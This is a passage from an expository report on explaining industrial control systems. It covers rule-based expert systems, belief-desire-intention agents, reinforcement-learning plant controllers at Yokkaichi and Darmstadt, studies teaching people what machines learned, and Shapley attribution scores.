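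The review may understate how much relevant industrial research exists, because its search required words such as "self-explaining" or "self-diagnosis" and would have missed work on tracing faults in plants that used other terms. Even so, Beyer and colleagues list Industry 4.0, the common name for highly networked and automated manufacturing, among the areas to which researchers have yet to extend self-explainability.

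## Explaining systems whose rules, goals and plans are written down

Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s explained their conclusions by displaying the written rules that led to them. Later designs also store goals and plans explicitly, which makes it possible to explain why a system chose one action over another.

### Replaying the rules

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules was that if an organism was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there was strong evidence that it was *Neisseria*. The program started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, looked for rules that could achieve it, and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked.

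Its explanations grew out of a debugging command. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that a developer had added a command to display the rule in use, and the team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. The team turned the command into WHY and later added HOW.

Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried in order to reach it, and whether each rule had succeeded. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital and the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying: the organism was already known to be a gram-negative rod, so if the infection came from outside the hospital, the organism probably belonged to a certain family of bacteria.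 A second WHY moved one level up the tree, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down, sometimes as far as a fact the doctor had typed in. To explain why it had not reached some other conclusion, MYCIN reported what had blocked the rules that could have produced it.

These replays were faithful because the tree recorded the steps the program had actually taken, but they were incomplete, as Clancey discovered when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact, so MYCIN could state the rule but not justify it. The order of its questions was equally hard to explain. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the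 order in which people had entered them, so it often asked one question before another only because of how the rules were numbered.

The tower's interlock has the same gap. A trace can show that the steam valve closed because the pressure stayed above 2 bar for ten seconds, which is enough for the night operator. An engineer who wants to raise the limit to 2.5 bar needs to know why somebody chose 2, and whether the vessel's strength or the product's quality depends on it. Recording such reasons beside the rules would help the engineer. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to see these justifications as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

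### Explaining the logic of a plant

In *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge*, Huuskonen (1997) applied these ideas to industry after studying power plants, steel mills, paper factories and physics experiments at CERN. Staff had either too little information or too much, and knowledge of the designers' reasons was especially scarce. At one power plant, stopping a large fan also stopped a small fan that cooled its bearing. The bearing overheated, so a protective rule restarted the small fan and raised an alarm. Operators could not dismiss the alarm without stopping the small fan, which the system did not allow while the large fan was running. A rule trace could show each of these steps, but not why the designers had forbidden the action that would clear the alarm.

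Huuskonen therefore sorted operators' questions by the knowledge needed to answer them. Factual questions are about what something is or where a pipe leads. Functional questions are about how something works, such as why a motor will not start. Strategic questions are about purpose, such as what an interlock is for. Software can often answer the first two kinds from the plant's drawings, code and data. Answering strategic questions requires a model that links equipment to the goals it serves, and somebody has to record those goals during design.

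Huuskonen's Lepo prototype dealt with functional questions about programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run sequences and interlocks. It translated a controller's code into a network of logic gates and combined this with a log of recent signals. If an operator asked why a pump had stopped, Lepo started at the pump's output and searched backwards for the inputs responsible. To keep the search short, it ignored inputs that could not have affected the result and looked first at those that had changed just before the pump stopped. The network for a paper-winding machine had about 1,500 nodes, but nearly 90 percent of its outputs depended on fewer than 80 of them, so such searches are practical at industrial scale.

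These shortcuts can produce wrong explanations. A signal that changes just before a pump stops may not have caused the stop, and Huuskonen warned that users might trust the answers too much. Lepo also could not explain control loops, which work with continuous quantities instead of on-off signals, and its explanations ended at the controller's own inputs. It could report that a temperature switch had tripped, but not what had happened in the process to trip it, which operators wanted to know.

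### How a belief-desire-intention agent chooses a plan

Rules that map a condition directly to an action do not record what the system is meant to achieve. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its goals explicitly. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning, but in software they are names for data. Beliefs are statements the agent treats as true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it is carrying out.

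Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define a plan as a triple (*τ*, *γ*, *β*). The trigger *τ* is the event that makes the plan relevant, the context condition *γ* must hold before the agent can use it, and the body *β* is a sequence of steps. The agent then works as follows:

1. Software turns sensor data into statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A belief revision function adds them to the set of beliefs *B* and, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains, makes sure that they do not contradict what is already there.
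2. A new belief or goal counts as an event, and the agent searches its library for plans with a matching trigger.
3. It keeps the plans whose context condition follows from its current beliefs, written *B* ⊨ *γ*.
4. It adopts one of these plans as an intention and carries out the body. Each step is either an action or a smaller plan, which the agent selects in the same way.

An explanation draws on a log of these steps. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the log typically contains all the agent's past mental states and actions, and software selects which beliefs and goals to report when somebody asks.

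That selection matters because most of the log is irrelevant to any one question. Wang and colleagues asked 33 students and academics to rate explanations of surprising behaviour by a kitchen robot. In one scenario, a user tells the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, but it leaves them on the table and goes to open the machine first. Participants rated explanations that gave the relevant circumstance as most useful, in this case that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. These explanations averaged 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for a long list of beliefs and 1.6 for the overall goal. The goal probably scored low because the user had set it. Other small studies found that people often preferred explanations that mentioned a goal, so the best selection depends on what the recipient already knows.

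### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a complete design built around such an agent. Its example is a wheeled rover in a store of steel drums holding low-level radioactive waste. The rover visits a series of waypoints and measures the radiation at each to check that the drums are intact. It must keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

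All information in the rover passes through a component called the Central Executive, which contains a BDI agent and an Explainer. The agent converts sensor readings into beliefs and chooses a plan, and the Central Executive sends commands to the wheels. The Explainer stores the raw readings, the beliefs, the plan and the event that triggered it, so it combines jobs that the MAB-EX framework assigns to separate stages. The Explainer can answer in text, speech or pictures, and can shorten its answers in an emergency. Engineers have to gather requirements from staff and regulators to determine what it must store and for whom.

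Suppose the rover is travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its sensors detect something in the way. The agent adds the belief that there is an obstacle between A and B. Because the rover must not collide with obstacles, this belief ends the current plan and triggers another, and the rover drives to Waypoint C. Later the operator asks, "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" The Explainer finds the change of plan in its record, then the belief that triggered it, then the sensor data behind the belief. It answers that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check.

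This answer links the decision to its evidence, a link the tower's night operator lacks. It does not explain why the rover chose C over another free waypoint. For that, the Explainer would also have to report how the agent ranked the remaining options.

### "Why this and not that?"

The operator's question about B and C is contrastive because the operator wants to know why one thing happened instead of another. Researchers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. The foil shows what the person finds surprising, so an explainer can use it to shorten the answer.

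Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, computes such answers from a tree of the agent's goals and plans. The example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, a colleague's office if the colleague, Ann, is there, or a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

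- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.

If the question is "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the only parts of the explanation that remain are that the agent had its own card and prefers to use it. The algorithm finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate and drops the reasons above that point, which apply to both actions. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that people ask about the first action they did not expect. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every possible one.

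For the rover, the method would leave out the goal of inspecting the store, which is as much a reason to visit B as C, and keep the obstacle. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers were significantly shorter than full ones. In a study with people, Winikoff found some evidence that participants preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased trust and the feeling of understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, which is a good reason to filter a trace before displaying it.

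People often leave the foil unstated, however, and combining every possible alternative makes the answer longer again. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to guess it instead. Their software scores every rule that could have produced a different result on four measures:

- How similar its conditions are to those of the rule that fired. This is the number of conditions the two rules share divided by the number of different conditions in both together.
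- Whether the person asking wrote the rule.
- How often the rule has fired.
- How often the system has already explained it to this person.

A standard ranking method then combines the scores into one number between 0 and 1. In a smart office test, a light outside a meeting room was orange because the room was occupied. Alice, who had just seen a group leave, asked why the light was orange.

| Rule Alice might have expected | Similarity | Alice's own rule | Times fired | Times explained | Combined score |
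|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room free: light turns green | 0.33 | Yes | 65 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Closing time: light turns off | 0 | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Rain at lunchtime: light turns blue | 0 | No | 4 | 4 | 0.36 |

The software correctly inferred that Alice expected green, and explained that the light was orange because sensors had detected people in the room. When Bob, who had written the rain rule, asked about the same orange light on a wet day, the software contrasted orange with blue. If no rule has fired, it reports which condition of the expected rule was not met. If there was a fault, it names it.

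The evidence for this method is four scenarios in which the developers decided what each person expected and made up the counts of past firings and explanations. In Bob's case, it was raining, so the condition for a blue light was apparently met too. The software explained why the orange rule had fired but failed to explain why it took priority over the blue one. In a plant, an interlock, a fixed limit and an operator's command can all apply to one valve, and the order of priority among them is often what explains the valve's behavior.

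### "Why can't you?"

A log records only what has already happened, so a nuclear inspector cannot rely on it to find out whether the rover will obey its safety rules. In Luckcuck and colleagues' second example, the inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. To answer, the Explainer has to start the agent's reasoning without letting the rover move, which they call a dry run.

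The Explainer identifies the plan that corresponds to the instruction "go to Waypoint X" and sends the instruction to the agent. The agent evaluates the plan against its current beliefs, including its map of the store. The plan fails because the map places X closer to a drum than the rules allow. The agent returns this result to the Explainer, which reports to the inspector that the distance rule prevents the move. Existing agents would probably need to be modified before another component could trigger their reasoning this way. The modified agent would also be useful before the rover exists, because engineers could connect it to a simulated store and query its safety rules one at a time.

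A dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs, whereas model checking automatically searches every state that a program can reach under the conditions the engineers specify. Luckcuck and colleagues propose writing the agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and checking it with a tool called Agent Java PathFinder. The tool checks the code that will run on the rover, rather than a separate model that might no longer match it. Engineers run the tool before the rover starts work, so it does not slow the rover down.

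They write the properties to check in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, with added symbols for beliefs, goals and intentions. One example is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, or ◇*B*(at destination), where ◇ means "eventually" and *B* means "the agent believes". The inspector's rule could be written as:

□ ¬(*B*(*X* is too close to a drum) ∧ *I*(go to *X*))

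Here □ stands for "always" and *I* for "the agent intends", so the formula means that the agent never intends to go to a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum. If the check succeeds, this is true in every situation the check covers, including those nobody thought to ask about.

The proof covers how the agent acts on its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If workers move a drum and nobody updates the map, the rover may drive up to it without violating the formula. Engineers can also prove the wrong property, so Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the formulas into ordinary language that staff can compare with what they require.

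### Where written plans run out

Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the rover's architecture, and no operator or inspector had used it. Its worked examples give good reason to think that the necessary information would be available, but they cannot show whether people would understand the answers or whether the Explainer would find them quickly enough.

The agent's plans must also be written in advance for a particular mission and place. This is reasonable in a waste store, where the layout is known and the tasks are few, but much harder in a plant with thousands of signals. Luckcuck and colleagues note that the approach should also work for systems that learn new plans, as long as the agent and the Explainer can both access the store of plans. The Explainer could then still trace which plan the agent chose and what triggered it. But a learned plan may come with no reason, in which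 case the Explainer could not justify it, which was also MYCIN's problem with tetracycline.

A more serious problem is that a belief at the start of the trace can be wrong. The belief that there is an obstacle ahead, for example, may come from a neural network that classifies camera images. If the network misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, the explanation will accurately report a false belief, but the trace won't show why the network made the mistake. Luckcuck and colleagues limit the damage by restricting neural networks to narrow tasks such as vision and leaving the main decisions to the agent. Showing the operator the image also helps, because a person can often recognise a shadow. It helps much less when the network misses a real obstacle, because there is then no belief or change of plan to explain, and the operator learns of the error only when the rover hits something.

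Sending everything through one component could also slow the rover down. Luckcuck and colleagues would therefore let components communicate directly, as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. This removes the delay, but the rover still has to store and search all that data. If the Central Executive fails, the rover also loses both its decision-maker and its Explainer. Winikoff's earlier proposal to give each component its own recorder and explainer avoids that dependence, but somebody then has to combine the partial answers.

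The restriction on neural networks is the main obstacle for the distillation tower, because the tower's learned controller decides how far to open the valves. The rover's networks only supply beliefs to an agent with readable plans. Engineers could put a BDI agent above the tower's controller to decide when the controller may run and when to return control of the valves to the operator. The agent could explain those decisions, but its trace would not show why the controller cut the steam at ten past three.

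## What is lost when designers do not know what a controller has learned

A planner with written goals can output the reasons for its actions because engineers wrote them down before it ran. A learned controller has no written reasons to output, because engineers define what counts as a good result and a training program searches for a way of acting that achieves it.

### How a controller learns by trial and error

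Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a learned controller in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store keep the factory warm, and the controller decides when each of them runs. Reinforcement learning describes such a task in four terms:

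- The state is the information the controller receives at a given moment. Here it includes the temperatures in the storage tanks, the demand for heat, which units are running and the price of electricity.
- An action is what the controller can do. Every three minutes it picks one of three settings for each of the four devices, which makes 81 combinations.
- The reward is a number that scores each step. It falls with the money spent on gas, electricity and maintenance, and with penalties for water that is too cold and for switching units on.
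- The policy is the rule that links states to actions, written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

Training takes place in a simulator. The program lets the policy run the simulated network for a week and records the rewards. It then adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that actions with better results than expected become more likely, and starts again. Some actions pay off only later, so the program maximises a sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted:

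*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes to it matter. If γ were 0.99, a euro saved 24 hours (480 steps) from now would count for less than a cent. A controller trained with this value would gain almost nothing from storing heat tonight for tomorrow's expensive hours.

The finished policy is a long list of numbers, usually the weights of a neural network. The training program changed each number because the change seemed to raise the total reward, without recording why. Designers wrote the reward, so they know what the whole policy is for, but they cannot say what any single number is for. Chaput, Cordier and Mille (2021), in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?*, point out that even the developers of the learning algorithms have no access to the meaning of the resulting decisions.

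Most industrial loops use a much simpler rule called PID control (proportional-integral-derivative). If *e* is the gap between the target and the measurement, the controller's output is:

*u* = *P*·*e* + *I*·∫*e* d*t* + *D*·d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present gap. The second grows while a gap persists, so it removes small errors that the first would leave. The third responds to how fast the gap is changing and damps sudden swings. An engineer chooses *P*, *I* and *D*, and knows which of them to suspect if a valve starts to swing back and forth. But the formula handles only one measurement and one target, so it cannot weigh purity against steam. Plants try reinforcement learning for problems of that kind.

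### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, had such a problem. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Two valves must be set to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much free waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can quickly upset this balance. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to adjust PID targets, could maintain this balance. Operators judged the valve positions from experience and typed them in.

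The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The two companies built a simulator of the tower and trained the controller on it, using an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Control Global reports that they sent it back for retraining if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted. One of the official checks was whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

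In a 35-day test that began on 17 January 2022, the controller set the valves without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. It then kept working through a year in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reports a steam saving of about 40 percent compared with the amount previously used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023 and still uses it, more than four years after the test. All these figures come from ENEOS, the customer, and Yokogawa, the supplier.

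Throughout, fixed rules limited what the controller could do. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Retraining a controller whose behaviour is hard to explain is a sensible precaution, but it favours behaviour that engineers can explain plausibly. Their explanation may not be faithful to what produces the behaviour. Retraining could also eliminate a good strategy just because it looks strange. Some strange behaviour remained at Yokkaichi, where ENEOS staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but it does not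 describe any explanation that operators received.

### Requirements that disappear into one score

An engineer can usually trace a rule in a hand-written control program back to the requirement it serves. A reward function adds all the requirements together, and training produces behaviour that raises the total.

The Darmstadt controller kept the heat store permanently active, switching it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat-and-power unit. This made the network more stable but did not exploit changes in electricity prices, which was one reason for having a heat store. Lademann and colleagues offer three possible causes: the controller had no forecasts, the reward may have done too little to encourage long-term savings, and the discount factor may have given later savings too little weight. They regard these as linked and did not test them separately.

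The manufacturer's requirement on running time did remain easy to trace. It specifies that the heat-and-power units should run for at least three hours on average, to limit wear. The team enforced a three-hour minimum with an ordinary written rule that removed the "off" option until the time was up. Anyone who asks why a unit is still running after two hours can read that rule. Moving a requirement from the reward to a fixed rule makes it traceable, but every such rule reduces the controller's freedom to find something better, which was the reason for training it.

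### From the simulator to the real plant

The same controller shows how hard it is to predict behaviour outside training conditions. It beat the factory's rule-based controller on cost, supply, efficiency and emissions in simulation, but did worse on cost, supply and efficiency on the real network.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
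| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean run of heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The simulation covered 90 days but the real test covered only three, and the real runs started from different temperatures, so the small differences in cost may not mean much. The temperature shortfall was three times that under the rules, which is harder to dismiss. It occurred even though the team had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the real network and matched the network's energy totals over two days to within 6 percent.

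A PID loop can also perform badly on a plant that differs from the engineer's model, but the engineer can work out from the formula what it will do at any reading, even one nobody has seen yet. With a learned policy, the engineer can only test one state at a time, and dozens of inputs produce far too many states to try. The problem extends beyond Darmstadt. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a persistent gap between successful simulations and use in real plants, and suggests that the huge number of trials many algorithms need may be one cause. Yokkaichi is an exception, although its controller has a narrower task, with two valves and one tower.

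### Finding a fault and correcting only that fault

During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nothing was wrong on those occasions, but the operators could not tell a clever move from a malfunction such as a failed sensor.

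When a PID loop produces an odd output, a technician can recalculate it from the reading and see which term caused it. With a learned controller, the technician can feed the recorded inputs back into the policy and check that it produces the same command. A match rules out a software or communication error, but not a bad policy or a false reading. Attribution scores such as SHAP may help narrow down the cause. In Darmstadt, faults were hard to tell apart even before training finished. When the team calibrated the simulator, several parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which could mean that either the model or the measurements were wrong.

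Chaput and colleagues recall that in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA listed "How do I correct an error?" among the questions that users of learned systems could not answer. Suppose the Darmstadt engineers wanted the heat store to switch less often. They could increase the penalty for switching and retrain, but this would change the balance between switching, cost and temperature, and the new policy might also run the boiler differently. They would have to repeat every test, including those the old policy had passed. If the controller were a written program, they could add a delay to one rule without changing the others.

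Changes to the plant cause the same trouble. Lademann and colleagues warn that worn equipment, an added component or a new electricity tariff may require engineers to update the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings. Yokogawa has given mixed accounts of Yokkaichi. It announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its later customer story says that a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown in spring 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

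ENEOS corrects its controller by replacing the whole thing. The current controller keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, and staff are working on a successor that should keep it within about 2 percent. If the successor performs poorly, they can go back to the old one. This limits the damage from a bad update but does not let anyone repair a single fault. A more modest use of learning would help. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes training only the parameters of the written recipes that operators already follow, so that an engineer can still read and edit the steps.

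### Who takes over, and who answers for harm

When ENEOS adopted the controller, its head of production technology, Masataka Masutani, said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the industry's severe challenges. A learned controller can maintain a plant's performance after they leave, but it does not preserve their skill. If operators at Yokkaichi switch the controller off, the plant returns to conventional operation, which on this tower used to mean a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. After more than four years of automatic control, some operators may have had little practice at this manual work, which the fallback depends on.

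ENEOS staff say that people can gain new know-how by watching the controller. They may well be right, but watching shows only what the controller does, and an operator also needs to know when to do the same. Suppose the controller reduces the steam shortly before rain. A trainee who copies this might not know whether the controller was responding to the air temperature, the liquid level or the waste heat, and so might reduce the steam on a day when the actual reason is absent.

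Responsibility is also harder to assign. Chaput and colleagues list responsibility among the reasons society demands explanations from AI. Neither company reports any accident at Yokkaichi, but their division of work shows what an investigator would face. JSR supplied the plant information, set the task and assessed safety, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system. If the controller contributed to an injury, the cause might be an error in the simulator, too much weight on saving steam, an engineer who approved behaviour that should have failed review, or an operator who did not step in. The investigator could find the faulty line in a written rule and the person who approved it, but with a learned policy, each party could point to another's contribution, and nobody could easily show which one produced the harmful action.

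Some human decisions remain visible. Many aims in Darmstadt, such as a reliable supply of heat, have no natural price, so somebody had to decide how much weight to give a cold tank against the gas bill. The team based those weights on the existing rule-based strategy. If a plant's operators record who chose such weights and why, those people can at least be held to account for the goals they gave the controller.

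### Operators also know more than they can say

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that the comparison with a PID loop is unfair. At Yokkaichi, the controller replaced people rather than a readable formula. If those people could have stated exactly how they set the valves, engineers could probably have programmed their method years earlier. Researchers call this knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words. Plants have always relied on it. They check the results, train people under supervision and install interlocks in case someone makes a mistake, and they could treat a controller the same way.

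There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. In *Reversing the Lens*, Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025) studied how skilled operators tune a particle accelerator, a task with no known best solution. They used archived records of the operators' actions to draw graphs of the subtasks, then grouped these with methods borrowed from explainable AI. The groups showed how operators break the job into simpler parts, and how this changes as they gain expertise. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes a similar point about tutors. Language models wrote down the tutors' unstated methods as guidelines, which novices then used to respond to students' mistakes. Tutoring is very different from running a control room, but if the title is right, asking experts is not always the best way to find out what they know.

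The argument about testing and barriers is also strong for a case like Yokkaichi. The process is continuous and well measured, and the controller sets only two valves. Operators watched its recommendations for six months before it acted, and the plant's safety system does not depend on it. If the plant had required a full account of the policy before letting it run, it would have lost four years of steam savings, and it is hard to name an accident that the account would have prevented.

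It works less well in Darmstadt, where a barrier was also in place. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range, the system returned control to the written rules. In production, that range runs from 45 to 85°C, while the target at the top of the tank is 70°C, so the water could be much too cool for the factory without triggering the fallback. An interlock or a fallback protects against states that engineers have declared unacceptable, but it does not detect a controller that performs poorly within the limits or help an operator judge whether a strange move is a good one. Testing has a similar gap, since the controller performed well for 90 days in simulation but was mediocre during three days in the factory.

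Human operators can also take part in diagnosis, correction and training, which a policy that only outputs valve positions cannot do. An operator who cannot explain every adjustment can still answer "Did you see that it had started to rain?" or say "I don't trust that thermometer". If a colleague tells the operator to stop relying on that thermometer, the rest of the operator's skill stays intact. People sometimes give reasons that are not the real ones, so their answers need checking too. The reply is a fair defence of running a learned controller behind good barriers, but it is of little use to the people who have to repair the controller or take over from it.

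### Teaching people what a machine has learned

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by both how accurate its results are and whether people can understand them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out his three criteria. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

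*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, places most modern machine learning in the weak category, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Darmstadt belong there too, on the published evidence. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) remarks, Michie's last criterion makes explanation an empirical question, because researchers can measure it. They compare the average score of people who received the explanation with that of people who learned alone:

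*E* = score with explanation − score without

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such test. They invented a chemistry problem in which students had to work out, from a few examples, which pairs of substances would react and give off heat. A program called Metagol, which learns logical rules from examples, found the correct rules. Of the 22 students asked to find them unaided, 13 tried and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules. A second group of 21, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

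This is a large gain, but Metagol's output was already a short set of rules in a programming language the students knew, and a neural network provides nothing comparable to read.

Even readable rules can make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, and half of them received explanations based on a strategy that a program had learned. The main comparison involved 58 people. Explanations helped them with positions they could win in two moves, made no difference when one move was enough, and made them worse when the win took three. The study concludes that explanations help only within a "cognitive window", where people can hold the explanation in mind and using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. Teaching in stages may help people use explanations that would otherwise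 fall outside that window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) breaks a learned program into concepts that build on one another, which helped people rediscover an efficient way to sort a list.

The newest test concerns fault-finding, which is closer to maintenance work. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Of the 144 people whose results they analysed, 40 learned alone, 62 read explanations that language models had written from a learned program, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Overall, neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on circuits or on two related problems. Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations raised circuit scores by about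 one standard deviation, but the language models' explanations did not help. Ai and colleagues treat this subgroup result as exploratory. Their main warning is that three language models used as judges, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated the machine-written explanations highly. A plant that relied on language models to approve its explanations could therefore end up with highly rated ones that do not help its operators learn.

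All these experiments began with a program that had learned readable rules. The best evidence about a neural network comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many human chess concepts reflected in the numbers inside its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

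Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people did not have, looking for patterns that separated its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if it was new compared with human games and if another network could learn it from examples, reasoning that people might be able to learn it too. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each concept they kept.

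Four grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. They had to work out the concepts from the moves, without any explanation in words, and the study includes examples where this failed. Because the study had only four participants and no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that people cannot, in principle, learn from the knowledge inside a neural network.

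It is unclear how much of a network's knowledge people could recover, because the parts that matter most for performance may be the hardest to translate into human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

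Teaching plant operators what a controller has learned would be harder than teaching chess grandmasters. Grandmasters are among the best learners in their field, they can see the whole position, and nothing breaks if they misunderstand. Operators see only a few sensor readings, and the effect of an action may take hours to appear. But a plant that trained its controller on a simulator already has the simulator and controller needed for Michie's test. ENEOS could have one group of operators run the simulated tower after studying the controller's actions and another run it without studying them, then compare how well each group holds the level and how much steam it uses. This would show whether people gain know-how by watching. It would also prepare some operators to take over the valves.

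## Attribution scores and how well they locate causes in a plant

When a learned model has no written reasons for its output, engineers most often use attribution, which scores each input after the fact by how much it contributed to that output. Factory inspection systems show these scores as heatmaps over photographs of parts, and some newer tools use a language model to turn them into sentences. In process plants, researchers have tested attribution mainly on anomaly detectors, which learn how a plant normally behaves and raise an alarm when it behaves differently. The alarm applies to the whole plant, so an operator still has to work out which of the plant's many signals to check.

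### Dividing an alarm between two sensors

The best-known attribution scores are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, they divide its output among its inputs in the same way.

Suppose a detector monitors a water tank using a level sensor and an inflow sensor. The inflow is high but the level is slightly low, and the detector's alarm score rises to 10. The score would be 0 with neither sensor, 2 with level alone and 4 with flow alone. To divide the 10 points between the sensors, software adds them one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages how much each one raises the score.

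| Order | Level adds | Flow adds |
|---|---|---|
| Level first, then flow | 2 | 8 |
| Flow first, then level | 6 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 6 |

The two readings account for only 6 of the 10 points when taken separately. The other 4 appear only when the detector has both readings, because a tank that is filling quickly should not have a low level. The method splits these 4 points equally between the two readings.

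For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

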